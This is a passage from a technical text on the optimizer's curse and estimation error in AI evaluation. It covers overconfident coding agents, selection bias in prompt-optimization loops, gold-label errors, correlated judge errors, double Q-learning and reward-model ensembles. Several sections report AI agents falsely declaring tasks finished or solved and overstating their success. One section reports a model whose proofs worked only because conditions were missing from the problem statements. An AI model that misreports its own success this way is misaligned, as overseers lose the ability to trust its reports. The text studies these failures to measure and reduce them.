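Comparing random with chosen versions identifies the easy tasks but doesn't distinguish noise from a bias toward certain formats. The new score does, but on its own it is a poor substitute for gold labels. Studies often report only how far the score falls when the same grader grades held-out tasks instead. That fall would be 11.3 points for the noisy agent and zero for the other two, even though all three overestimate their versions by about the same amount.

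A low average error on random options is weak evidence about the error on chosen ones. A team that checked the format-loving grader on random programs would find an average error of zero, but would still overrate the version it shipped by 11.3 points. The spread of the errors is a better warning than their average, because choosing by score favours options that the grader overrates. However, a small sample can easily miss a rare fault.

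*AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents translate advanced mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, provides a real example of a low average error. Agents stated at the end of each task whether they had solved it, and 2,959 of 2,969 statements agreed with an independent grader. All ten errors were false claims of success, so on average the agents overestimated their success rate by about a third of a percentage point. A user who keeps only the claimed successes keeps all ten errors but discards the correct reports of failure, which raises the error rate. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash made four false claims in 340 reports. If it had solved 36 problems, four of its 40 claims of success, or one in ten, would have been false.

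### Overestimates on randomly drawn tasks

Most agents judge themselves far less accurately. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. A second agent, running on the same model, then read the task and the finished patch and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could read the code but not run it. The benchmark's tests supplied the gold labels.

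The researchers also asked the agent for estimates before the attempt, when it had only the task and the existing code. After the attempt, they asked once more and told it to look for bugs before giving a number.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the attempt | Predicted after the attempt | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
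| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

With 100 tasks, the standard error of each success rate is four to five points, so sampling luck cannot explain gaps of 34 to 55 points after the attempt. The errors also lean heavily toward overestimation. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the predictions for failed tasks were at least 70 percent, while only 11 percent of the predictions for solved tasks were below 30 percent.

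Choosing among options cannot easily explain this overestimate. The researchers picked the tasks at random, and the reviewing agent saw one patch per task, so this is the K = 1 end of the curve. An agent may still try several fixes and submit the one that looks best. But the predictions were just as inflated before any patch existed, when the agent could at most have been choosing among imagined plans.

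For each task, Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the predictions made before and after the attempt. This selection raised the overestimate by 7 to 12 points compared with averaging the two, but the averages were already 36 to 66 points too high.

The gap does not come from models favouring their own work either. On 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini scored GPT's patches higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches 74 percent and Gemini's 51 percent, and Gemini gave GPT's patches 91 percent and its own 72 percent.

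### An offset that depends on the question

For a given model, the gap on random tasks (b) depends on when and how someone asks for the prediction. When Kaddour and colleagues showed the reviewing agent an unfinished attempt, Claude's average prediction was 58 percent a quarter of the way through, 37 percent at the halfway point and 17 percent at three quarters, which was ten points too low. The drop carried hardly any information about whether an attempt would succeed, since predictions fell for successful and failed attempts alike.

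In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the opposite trend: all the Claude Sonnet models they tested on 500 software tasks grew more overconfident as they worked. Their working agent estimated its own chances after each step, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record and look for signs of confusion. The models also differed, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show that an offset from one set-up cannot be carried over to another.

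In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding tasks in a row, selected so that it could solve half of them, and told it the result of each task it accepted. Some models became less overconfident with this feedback, but all still overestimated their success at the ninth task, predicting it more than half the time on average.

Newer agents also overestimate their success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on tasks that require typing commands into a terminal. They then ran 32 attempts per task to measure the true success rate rather than a single pass or fail. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average overestimate was 13 points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and 22 and 38 points for two small ones. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2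 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

### Do bug-finding prompts add information?

Asking for bugs reduced the overestimate by 13 to 15 points in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues. The prompt may lower every estimate by the same amount, which changes only b and not the ranking of patches. Or it may lower the estimates of bad patches more than those of good ones, which reduces the errors that differ between options.

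The researchers compared the average drop on patches that passed the tests with the drop on patches that failed. For GPT the drops were almost equal, at 11 and 12 points. Gemini's drops were 5 points on passing patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's were 8 and 16. The prompt therefore seems to have helped Gemini and Claude recognise failing patches, though with so few tasks neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

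AUROC, a ranking measure, supports this. It is the probability that a randomly picked success has a higher estimate than a randomly picked failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Looking for bugs raised it from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.55 for GPT. Estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks at least as well as ordinary review did, with AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. Seeing a plausible patch may distract a reviewer from how hard the task is, but the intervals around these figures are wide.

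For GPT, a formula that maps stated probabilities to observed success rates did better than the bug-finding prompt. It cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed rates within groups of similar predictions, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. However, Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that an agent can bring this error near zero by always stating its average success rate, which removes the offset but doesn't distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail.

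Hathidara trained a small agent to predict the outcome of household tasks in a text-based game. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, largely because the agent learned that it usually fails. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programs, where recalibrated probabilities fitted the outcomes much better but predicted them barely better than the benchmark's overall pass rate did.

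An agent choosing among several patches for the same task must also tell good attempts from bad ones at equal difficulty. These ranking figures measure a slightly different skill, because Kaddour and colleagues compared patches for different tasks, so a reviewer could score well just by knowing which tasks are hard. Hathidara measured both skills in the untrained agent. Early in an attempt, its confidence ranked tasks with an AUROC of 0.83, but attempts at the same task with only 0.61.

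### How much of the gap is task difficulty?

The SWE-bench Pro sample came entirely from a benchmark on which these models usually fail. People tend to overrate themselves on hard questions and underrate themselves on easy ones, and language models do the same. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect by asking eleven models to guess a person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was right within a given number of years. Life tables supply the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2 percent, while the true probability was 9.6 percent. For guesses within twenty years, the stated probability averaged 80.5 percent, while the true probability was 92.0 percent.

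The researchers attribute this to confidence being only a noisy signal of accuracy. For example, an agent that cannot tell hard tasks from easy ones might always predict a 50 percent chance of success. If it succeeds on half of all tasks, its average error is zero. But it will look badly overconfident on a benchmark of its hardest tasks, because the benchmark's designers selected tasks with a low true success rate. An offset measured on one benchmark may therefore shrink or change sign on another. This selection effect differs from the optimizer's curse, which comes from selecting on the estimates rather than the true values.

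A rough calculation suggests that difficulty explains only part of the gap for coding agents. On a straight line through the two points from the life-expectancy questions, confidence matches accuracy at about 66 percent. It exceeds accuracy by 13 points when accuracy is 35 percent and by 19 points when accuracy is 22 percent. The coding agents' gaps after the attempt were two to three times as large. The models and questions differ, so this comparison only indicates scale.

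The terminal agents of Suvarna and colleagues provide more direct evidence. The success rate of the small model Tmax-9B fell from 55 percent on the easier benchmark to 32 percent on the harder one. Its predictions fell almost as much, so its overestimate grew only from 22 to 24 points. The other two models behaved similarly. All three models predicted less success on the harder tasks, but their predictions were still too high, which fits an offset better than a failure to recognise difficulty.

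### When only chosen tasks have gold labels

A study can find a large overestimate without being able to tell how much of it comes from noise and how much from systematic error. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) let ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose a hundred unproved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. An audit left 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open when the model made its predictions. The average prediction was 61.7 percent, and the model settled nine problems, or 10.3 percent.

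The total overestimate is thus 51 points, but the model had searched a whole field for problems that looked promising. Even an unbiased forecaster would overrate such a list if its estimates were noisy. Separating the effect of noise from systematic error would require a set of conjectures that someone else drew at random, with the model's prediction and a real attempt for each.

The predictions were still informative. The model settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance, compared with five of the other 70. Picking the highest-rated problems would have been sensible, even though their ratings were far too high.

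### Overestimates that come from choosing

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied an agent that chooses repeatedly. In each round, a language model working under a short written instruction receives four of its mistakes and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores the new versions on a fixed selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. After up to twenty rounds, Hu and Tang compared the final instruction's selection score with its accuracy on 600 held-out items.

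They used three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and school arithmetic (GSM8K). They fixed their hypotheses before the main runs and repeated each setting eight times. They took the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The next table shows the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, in points.

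| Model and task | 16 selection items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points over the run, which would have looked like steady progress in the loop's own log, but held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started.

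Keeping a rewrite only if it scores better is a form of selection, even when there is just one candidate. Suppose a rewrite is truly worse than the current instruction by e, and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of e. The measurements are right on average over all such rewrites. But the loop accepts a rewrite only when noise outweighs its disadvantage, which happens 16 percent of the time, and the measured differences for accepted rewrites are too high by 1.53e on average. The loop therefore records an average gain of 0.53e for rewrites that are actually worse by e. Such rewrites are common, since in runs where Hu and Tang tested every candidate on the held-out items, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites after the first round were improvements.

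### Why dependence on sample size points to noise

Using sixteen times as many items reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of four. If the overestimate comes from choosing among noisy scores, it should be proportional to t²/√(s² + t²), the formula for the expected curve, where t is now the noise in the scores and s is the spread of the true values. It should therefore shrink by a factor of four if the candidates are equally good (s = 0), and by nearly sixteen if they differ by much more than the noise. In the table, the overestimates shrink by factors of about 12, 13, 5 and 4.

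This is only a rough check, because the formula describes a single choice and the loop makes up to twenty on the same items. Hu and Tang made a closer check on rewrites accepted in the first round, before the loop reused any items. They predicted the average overstatement from the disagreement between candidates on individual items and from a separate pilot experiment. With 16 items they predicted 9.0 points and observed 9.1, and with 64 items they predicted 3.8 and observed 3.2. Predictions for single settings were off by as much as six points.

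A systematic error would not shrink like this as the number of selection items grew. If the selection items had been easier than the held-out ones by design, 256 of them would have been as misleading as 16. Similarly, testing the coding agents on more tasks would not shrink GPT-5.2-Codex's 38-point gap, but would only make the estimate of it more precise.

The noise comes from which items happen to be in the selection set, so rerunning the final instruction on the same 16 items would not remove it. The same rule marks both sets of items, so the experiment could not detect a bias in that rule toward some style of answer. The risk of such a bias is small for tasks with one correct label or number, but it would be larger for essays.

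### Prompt optimizers

The same overestimate appears in GEPA and MIPROv2, two published tools that improve instructions automatically. GEPA rewrites an instruction in response to its failures and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, GEPA's gain on TREC was 38.8 points on the validation set but 19.2 on held-out data. On Banking77, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most three points.

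However, part of this contrast comes from the number of candidates. Larger validation sets use up the budget faster, so GEPA had found only three candidates with 256 items. When Hu and Tang extended the budget to 2,250 answers, GEPA found 9 candidates with 256 items and 91 with 16. The overstatement on TREC was then 26.5 points with the small set and slightly negative with the large one, but the noise and the number of candidates both differed between the two sets.

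MIPROv2 allows a fairer comparison because it proposes a fixed pool of instructions at the start and then searches among them. On Banking77, its overstatement was 6.6 points with 16 items and 2.4 points with 256, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). On TREC, the instructions it chose with 256 items gained 5.6 points more on held-out data than those it chose with 16, so noise had also led it to choose worse instructions there.

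### What a small audit can measure

To audit a finished loop, Hu and Tang scored its starting instruction and the instruction entering its last round on 64 items not used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. The audit removed the 10.8-point average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error of a single report from 15.5 points to 5.7.

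An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. The typical error was 10.7 points with 16 audit items and 4.4 with 128. So 64 items are enough to detect that a reported gain of 25 points is almost entirely false, but confirming a gain of a few points takes several hundred. Averaging audits over many runs also improves precision when the question is whether loops of this kind overstate their gains, rather than how good one particular instruction is.

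### Errors in the gold labels

Gold labels have errors of their own, and the test reports only the difference:

estimate − gold label = (estimate − true value) − (gold label − true value)

Random errors in the labels average out if they are unrelated to the estimates. Errors shared by the labels and the estimates cancel when the two are compared, which hides the overestimate. If the people who label programs have half the invented grader's bias toward certain formats, the test will detect about 5.7 of the 11.3 points, and if they have all of it, the test will detect none.

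Even rare label errors can matter. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had agents design mechanical parts and used geometry software to check the results against the specification. They counted silent failures, in which an agent produced a valid solid and declared it finished although it missed at least one requirement. When they regraded 519 designs with stricter checks, 18 verdicts (3.5 percent) changed, all from pass to fail. This raised the number of silent failures from 31 to 48, because the looser checks had missed the same faults as the agents.

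Strict verdicts can also be wrong. In a separate set of designs, an engineer who did not know the verdicts overturned 3 of 18 silent failures. This excludes a bracket whose description could mean a depth of either 40 or 48 millimetres.

A capable agent may also find gaps in a gold label without anyone intending it. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra produced answers to eleven of the conjectures that were open when it made its predictions. Two of these answers worked only because Khaitan and colleagues had left conditions out of the problem statements. In one case, setting a constant to zero made an equation trivially true. Lean was right to accept both proofs, because they proved the statements as written. The count fell from eleven to nine only after a comparison with the original conjectures.

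Tests used to label software have a similar weakness. Rodrigues and colleagues cite an audit which found that weak tests had passed hundreds of faulty patches in SWE-bench, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro. If SWE-bench Pro's tests are also too lenient, the coding agents' true success rates are lower than the measured 22 to 35 percent, and their overestimates are larger than reported.

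### Reusing held-out data

A held-out set is no longer held out once someone uses its results to make a choice. Suppose a team tests ten equally good versions on the same 64 held-out tasks and ships the one with the highest pass rate. If the true pass rates are near one half and the errors are independent, each measured rate has a standard deviation of 6.25 points, and the winner's is 9.6 points too high on average. The team needs new tasks to find out how good the winner is.

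Hu and Tang's loops used the same selection set in every round, and the overestimate grew over the rounds. With 16 items, the current instruction's score was on average 7.6 points too high in the first three rounds, 11.8 points in rounds four to ten and 13.6 points after that. With 256 items, the figures were 0.0, 0.7 and 1.7. All of these figures are after subtracting any luck the starting instruction had with the selection items.

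The overestimate grows more slowly in later rounds, possibly because a new candidate must outscore the current instruction on the same items that gave it a lucky high score. Once an instruction had been selected, later replacements with 16 items overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, whereas Hu and Tang's model for fresh items implied 9.7. If this explanation is right, reusing items makes the loop less likely to make further changes, but also keeps an instruction that was chosen partly by luck. Drawing new selection items in every round would avoid the problem in principle, but in the one setting where they tried it, with three runs, the final instruction was no better.

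Held-out data can also overlap with the selection data from the start. Hu and Tang split their items by ID number and later found that twelve TREC questions in the held-out set also appeared word for word among the remaining items. Excluding them changed the estimated benefit of a larger selection set by at most about 0.2 points.

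## Do the errors repeat across options and across estimators?

A gold label shows how large an error is, but not whether the agent would make it again. To find that out, an analyst can look at which errors occur together. Errors can correlate between options, so that the agent overrates or underrates everything it considers in one decision. This weakens the optimizer's curse. Errors can also correlate between estimators, so that two graders, or two runs of one grader, overrate the same option. This makes the curse harder to detect.

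### Errors that all options share

If the agent always has to pick an option, a shared error c, such as the teacher's good mood, doesn't change the ranking and averages out over many decisions. It doesn't average out if the agent can decline to choose. Suppose a firm considers several projects each year, all of which would in truth just break even. Every estimate uses the same demand forecast, and the forecast's error shifts them all equally, with a standard deviation of 8 million. The firm invests only if the best estimate is above zero, so in every year it invests, the forecast was too high, by 6.4 million on average. The error affects whether the firm invests, though not which project it picks. This is because the value of doing nothing contains no forecast error, so c differs between the options once doing nothing is one of them.

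The errors from a single decision are not enough to separate c from the constant offset b. If a teacher marks all ten essays in a pile about three points too high, the teacher may have been in a good mood that day or may always be generous. If the teacher marks piles on many different days, the average error over all piles estimates b, and the spread of the piles' average errors around that overall average estimates the size of c.

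Correlation between the options' errors often arises because the agent scores every option on the same test items, so it doesn't prove systematic error. If the forty practice tasks happen to be easy, every version of the scaffold gets too high a score, and a fresh set of tasks would give a different error. An analyst can check this by giving each option its own set of tasks; if the correlation disappears, the shared items caused it.

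### Shared and separate test items

Noise that options share also limits how much an agent can overestimate its choice. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) proved in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* that the largest of M options' errors averages at most a constant times √V, where V is the sum of the options' noise variances. The chosen option's error cannot exceed the largest one, so its average has the same bound. The constant depends on how the errors are related.

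| Noise | Largest possible constant | Constant for eight options |
|---|---|---|
| Any dependence | √((M − 1)/M) | 0.94 |
| No two options negatively correlated | (M − 1)/M | 0.88 |
| Independent | √((M − 1)/(2M)) | 0.66 |
| Independent and identically distributed | (M − 1)/√(M(2M − 1)) | 0.64 |

Statisticians already knew the bounds for arbitrary dependence and for identically distributed noise, but the two bounds in between are new. For comparison, eight independent normal errors of equal size give 0.50.

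Ordinary positive correlation between the options' errors leads to less overestimation than independence does, because an error that two options share cannot put one ahead of the other. The table may seem to suggest the opposite because it gives worst cases, and the class without negative correlations includes some odd distributions in which the errors are uncorrelated but still depend on one another.

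Viakhirev and colleagues measured this with eight configurations of one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that differed in output randomness, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether the model reasoned before answering. They ran each configuration on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, and treated its accuracy on these as its true value. They then simulated a team that has only 64 questions. The team can test every configuration on the same 64 or give each configuration eight questions of its own. The table below shows averages over 20,000 simulations, in percentage points.

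| | 64 shared questions | 8 separate questions each |
|---|---|---|
| Winning score minus true value of the best configuration | 3.09 | 18.87 |
| True value of the best minus true value of the winner | 0.44 | 2.54 |
| Overestimate of the winner | 3.53 | 21.41 |
| Largest of the eight errors | 5.15 | 24.07 |

The paper reports the first row as the optimism of the selection. This row compares the winning score with the best configuration, which the team did not always pick, so the overestimate of the winner is the sum of the first two rows.

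Most of this advantage comes from sample size, since sharing gives each configuration eight times as many questions. That alone divides the standard deviation of each score by √8, or about 2.8, which would reduce the average largest error from 24.1 points to about 8.5. The measured figure is 5.2, so correlation accounts for a further factor of about 1.7. If the errors are normal, this would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.6 between any two configurations. Sharing also requires 512 model runs instead of 64, so the comparison is fair for a team short of labelled questions but not for one short of computing power.

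The same pattern held for other tests and for small image and medical classifiers. Optimism was lower with sharing in all 220 comparisons precise enough to judge. But the language-model candidates were all variants of one model, so they probably get the same questions wrong more often than unrelated models would.

Shared items cannot protect against a set of items that favours one option. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, studied image classifiers that can adapt to incoming pictures in several ways, with a controller that labels a few pictures to decide which way to use. Each label scores all the candidates at once, and where two candidates make the same prediction, it cannot favour either. Suppose the better candidate has a true lead of Δ, but the labelled pictures are unrepresentative and shift the measured lead by h. If the difference on a single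 picture has standard deviation σ, the probability of choosing the wrong candidate after m labels is approximately

Φ(−√m × (Δ + h)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a true lead of two points, a shift of minus three and a σ of fifty. The controller then chooses wrongly 58 percent of the time with 100 labels and 98 percent of the time with 10,000. More labels shrink the noise around a measured lead that has the wrong sign.

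### A table of options and estimators

Correlation between estimators gives more direct evidence about whether an error recurs. Suppose a team has gold labels for four programs. It scores them with a language-model judge, whose scores vary from run to run, and with a trained scoring model, which always gives a program the same score. The team runs the judge twice, then subtracts each program's gold label from its scores. The table below shows the errors in points.

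| Program | Judge, first run | Judge, second run | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, neat layout | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| B, neat layout | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| C, untidy layout | 4 | −6 | −4 |
| D, untidy layout | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Each part of the judge's error comes from a different feature of the table:

- **Constant offset, b.** The judge's eight errors average 5 points.
- **Shared error, c.** The averages of the two runs lie 2 points above and 2 points below that offset.
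- **Option-specific systematic error, a_i.** Subtracting each run's average leaves 9, 3, −3 and −9 in the first run and 9, 3, −9 and −3 in the second. Multiplying the two figures for each program and averaging the products gives the covariance, (81 + 9 + 27 + 27)/4 = 36. Noise that changes between runs adds nothing to the covariance on average, so 36 is the variance of a_i, and its standard deviation is 6 points.
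- **Option-specific noise, e_i.** Within each run, the variance of the errors is 45. Taking away the 36 that recurs leaves 9, a standard deviation of 3 points.

These invented numbers come from a judge that adds six points for a neat layout and subtracts six for an untidy one. Averaging each program's figures over the two runs gives 9, 3, −6 and −6, which are close to those values but still include some noise. The noise cancels exactly in the covariance only because the example was built that way. A real table needs many more options, and many runs or decisions to separate b from c.

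The correlation between the two runs is 36/45, or 0.8. If the errors are normal, this is also the share of the overestimate due to selection that would remain if the judge scored its winner again. The correlation would be zero for the agent with noisy scores and one for the agent whose grader rewards format, though the growth formula gives the same result for both.

The covariance between the judge and the scoring model is 24 in both runs. Independent noise cannot explain this, so the two estimators share a preference. The preference adds six points to the judge's scores and four to the scoring model's. Using the scoring model to check the judge's choice would therefore reveal only part of the overestimate, because the same preference also raises the scoring model's score.

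The columns must come from separate data. If two judges assess results from the same forty tasks, the luck of those tasks affects both, and it would be mistaken for systematic error in the covariance. Randomly splitting one data set solves this problem only for cases like those in the data set, because a bias that is stable across splits can still change on other kinds of cases.

Errors in the gold labels cause a similar problem. The team subtracts the same gold label from every score in a row, so a mistake in the label shifts every error in that row by the same amount. Random label errors with a standard deviation of three points would add 9 to every covariance in the table and make the estimators look more alike than they are. Using a separate gold measurement for each column avoids this.

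### What agreement cannot show

Without gold labels, the estimates alone can never reveal an error that all the estimators make. To prove this, write estimator j's score for option i as

score_ij = v_i + s_i + u_ij

where v_i is the true value, s_i is the error that every estimator makes on this option, and u_ij is the remaining error. Now imagine a second world in which the true value is v_i + s_i and the estimators share no error. Every score is the same in both worlds. An essay worth 70 that all judges overrate by ten points gets exactly the same marks as an essay worth 80 that none of them overrates. No calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases, however many judges there are.

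The difference between two estimators' scores is u_ij − u_ik, which does not contain s_i, so their disagreement measures only the error that differs between them. This error is noise if the estimators are two runs of the same judge, but it also includes systematic errors specific to each judge if the judges are different.

Averaging has the same limit. If n estimators have errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). It shrinks as n grows, but never below ρσ².

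Kaddour and colleagues found that their three models often agreed on wrong predictions. When the models predicted the outcome of the hundred software tasks before any attempt, they agreed on success or failure in 87 percent of cases, counting a probability of at least one half as a prediction of success. Only 13 percent of those agreements were right. When the models reviewed finished patches with instructions to look for bugs, they agreed in 44 percent of cases, and 38 percent of those agreements were right. The number of tasks on which the models agreed but were wrong fell from about 76 to about 27.

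This agreement doesn't show that the models misjudged the same tasks. All three were badly overconfident before the attempt, and models that predict success on almost every task will usually agree even if their remaining errors are unrelated. In the table of estimators, subtracting each column's average before comparing errors avoids this problem.

### Double Q-learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have built a second estimate into the learning process. In standard Q-learning, an agent updates its estimate of an action's value toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It uses the same estimates to find that next action and to value it, so errors that make an action look best also inflate the update.

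Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂. Each experience updates only one of them, chosen at random. To update Q₁, the agent finds the next action that Q₁ rates highest but takes its value from Q₂:

target = reward + γ × Q₂(next state, action with the highest Q₁)

where γ is the discount factor. If Q₁ rates an action highest because of a lucky error, Q₂ probably lacks that error.

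van Hasselt and colleagues tried this on their ten fitted curves, where the errors contain no randomness. They took the second estimate for each action from a curve fitted at other states, and most of the overestimate disappeared. The method worked on systematic errors because the two curves for each action were wrong in different places. If the researchers had fitted both curves at the same states, the curves would have been identical, and the second would have confirmed every overestimate of the first. What matters for the method is thus whether the two estimators share an error.

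The second estimate can also be too low, because it is right on average for the action the agent chose, while Q-learning needs the value of the best action. Van Hasselt (2013) proved in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the average of an independent, unbiased second estimate never exceeds the best action's value, and is below it whenever the agent has some chance of choosing an inferior action. If all actions are equally good, the agent cannot choose an inferior one, so the second estimate is unbiased. This is also the case where the single estimate is most biased.

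Suppose three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, and an agent picks the one with the highest estimate when the noise has a standard deviation of one. The option it picks is worth 0.68 on average. The winning estimate averages 1.22, while a fresh estimate of the same option averages 0.68, matching the option's true value on average. The best option is worth 1, so the winning estimate overstates the best option's value by 0.22 on average and the fresh estimate understates it by 0.32. According to van Hasselt, no estimator of the best option's value is unbiased for every set of normally distributed options.

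Underestimation can harm learning too. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) let an agent choose between a safe exit worth zero and a branch with eight actions that gave very noisy rewards. When the branch was slightly better than the exit, ordinary Q-learning found the right policy fastest, while double Q-learning undervalued the branch and settled on a worse policy. When the branch was slightly worse, double Q-learning found the right policy fastest.

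Their own method takes the lowest of N estimates for each action and then picks the action with the highest minimum. They derived the resulting bias for equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −τ and τ. With eight actions and no discounting, their formula gives a bias of 0.78τ for one estimator, 0.40τ for two, 0.13τ for three and −0.06τ for four. If all the estimators made identical errors, their estimates would be equal, and the bias would stay at 0.78τ however many the agent used.

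Estimators are rarely independent in practice. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) also takes the lower of two estimates, and points out that its two estimators learn from the same stored experience and from each other. *Deep Double Q-learning* trains both value functions, whereas Double DQN uses an older copy of one as the second. This reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and gave better results on 47 of 57 Atari games, but the two value functions share all but their last layer and learn from the same stored experience.

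### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models have tried to limit reward-model errors in a similar way. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five reward models instead of one. All five started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data, differing only in the random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer.

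The researchers combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty that grew with the variance between the models. In their main setting, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-N up to 12,500 answers, the gold score eventually fell when they used the average, but not when they used the lowest score or the penalty. Much of the harmful error therefore seems to have depended on the seed. The gold score came from the model that had labelled the training data, so the experiment could not show where that model departs from human judgement.

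In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and turned each into five reward models, which gave 25 for every task and model size. This let them check how much of a winner's score remains when a different reward model scores it.

For one task, models wrote 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and a reward model with three billion parameters picked the best. It scored its winners 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models from the same pretrained model gave the winners 2.63, and those from a different one gave 2.35. Changing only the later training therefore removed 11 percent of the winners' apparent lead over a random summary, and changing the pretraining as well removed 24 percent. An analyst who varied only the later training would have found less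 than half of the overestimate found by varying both. The remaining 76 percent may be real quality or error common to all 25 models, and the analyst could not tell which from their scores.

Ensembles still improved the choice of summary. A larger reward model, used as the evaluator, scored the chosen summary above one from the original model 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3 percent with five that shared their pretraining, and 90.0 percent with five pretrained separately.

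The ensemble did not remove errors that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models to train a chat assistant, rather than to choose among its answers, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length, and a model trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. The individual reward models all favored these patterns, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the errors.

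The evaluator could also share these errors. Training looked more successful when the evaluator was the larger reward model, which had learned from the same preference data, than when it was a separate language model that had not been trained on those data.

### How independent are language-model judges?

Teams also ask several language models to judge the same answer and accept the majority verdict. To find out how much a panel adds, researchers compare its verdicts with gold labels and compute the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors. The effective number of judges is then

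n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as that of the panel. With ρ = 0.39, no panel can be worth more than about 2.6 judges, however large it is.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a correlation of this size among nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such case would have been expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 percent of the time.

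Errors can coincide just because some items are hard. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed, but most of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy remained. However, where annotators were nearly evenly split, the majority label may be doubtful, and nine judges who all contradict it will appear to share an error.

Better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that accurate ones were especially likely to give the same wrong answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern among judges that picked the better of two responses. The table shows four of their panels on the same 400 pairs.

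| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the few errors they make are hard to catch by asking another of them. They still formed the most accurate panel, so a high error correlation is no reason to replace good judges with worse ones.

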